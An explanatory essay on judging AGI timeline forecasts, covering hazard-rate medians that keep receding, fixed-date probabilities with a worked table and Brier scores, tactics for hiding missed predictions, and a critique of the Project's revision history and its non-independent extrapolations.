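A forecaster can honestly keep pushing back a predicted date, even though it looks like an excuse. Suppose Vera believes that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always about three years away. In January 2026 she says early 2029, and in January 2028 she says early 2031, although she still puts the chance at 20% a year.

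A forecast is easier to check if it gives a probability for a fixed date. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, then in January 2026 she should put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That figure should fall each January if AGI still hasn't arrived.

| January of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
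| 2026 | 67% |
| 2027 | 59% |
| 2028 | 49% |
| 2029 | 36% |
| 2030 | 20% |

In January 2026 she gave a 67% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2030. She saw a 20% chance that it would arrive that year, which would raise her forecast to 100%, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower her forecast to 59%. These average to 67%, so the falls in her forecast don't mean that she expected to be wrong. Every forecast is scored at the end of 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived, the 67% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.45, and her later 20% forecast gets a better score of 0.04 but doesn't erase the earlier one.

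Forecasters can hide a miss by moving the date. They announce 2027, say 2030 as 2027 approaches, and talk as if they had always meant 2030. They can also keep the date and loosen the definition of AGI until some system meets it. A public history of revisions exposes both tactics if it shows the old forecasts and definitions next to the new ones and gives a reason for each change. Revisions in both directions are also reassuring, because someone who only wants to avoid a miss has no reason to move a date earlier. In spring 2026, the Project moved its dates earlier and gave reasons that outsiders could check, including faster growth in METR's time horizons.

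The Project's history has gaps. Many entries quote public statements Kokotajlo or Lifland made at the time, but Kokotajlo's figure of 2070 is a rough conversion of a different forecast, a 30% chance by 2040. Lifland writes twice that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind. The Project has also edited its supporting documents to match its new policy of assuming the fastest feasible progress. It announced the edit, but readers may need an archived copy to see the earlier wording.

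In August 2026, Kokotajlo's extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which he also took as some reason to trust them more. But the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three. The Project acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously steered towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his numbers. The agreement would have been much better evidence if each forecaster had filed the inputs with someone else before running the calculation.
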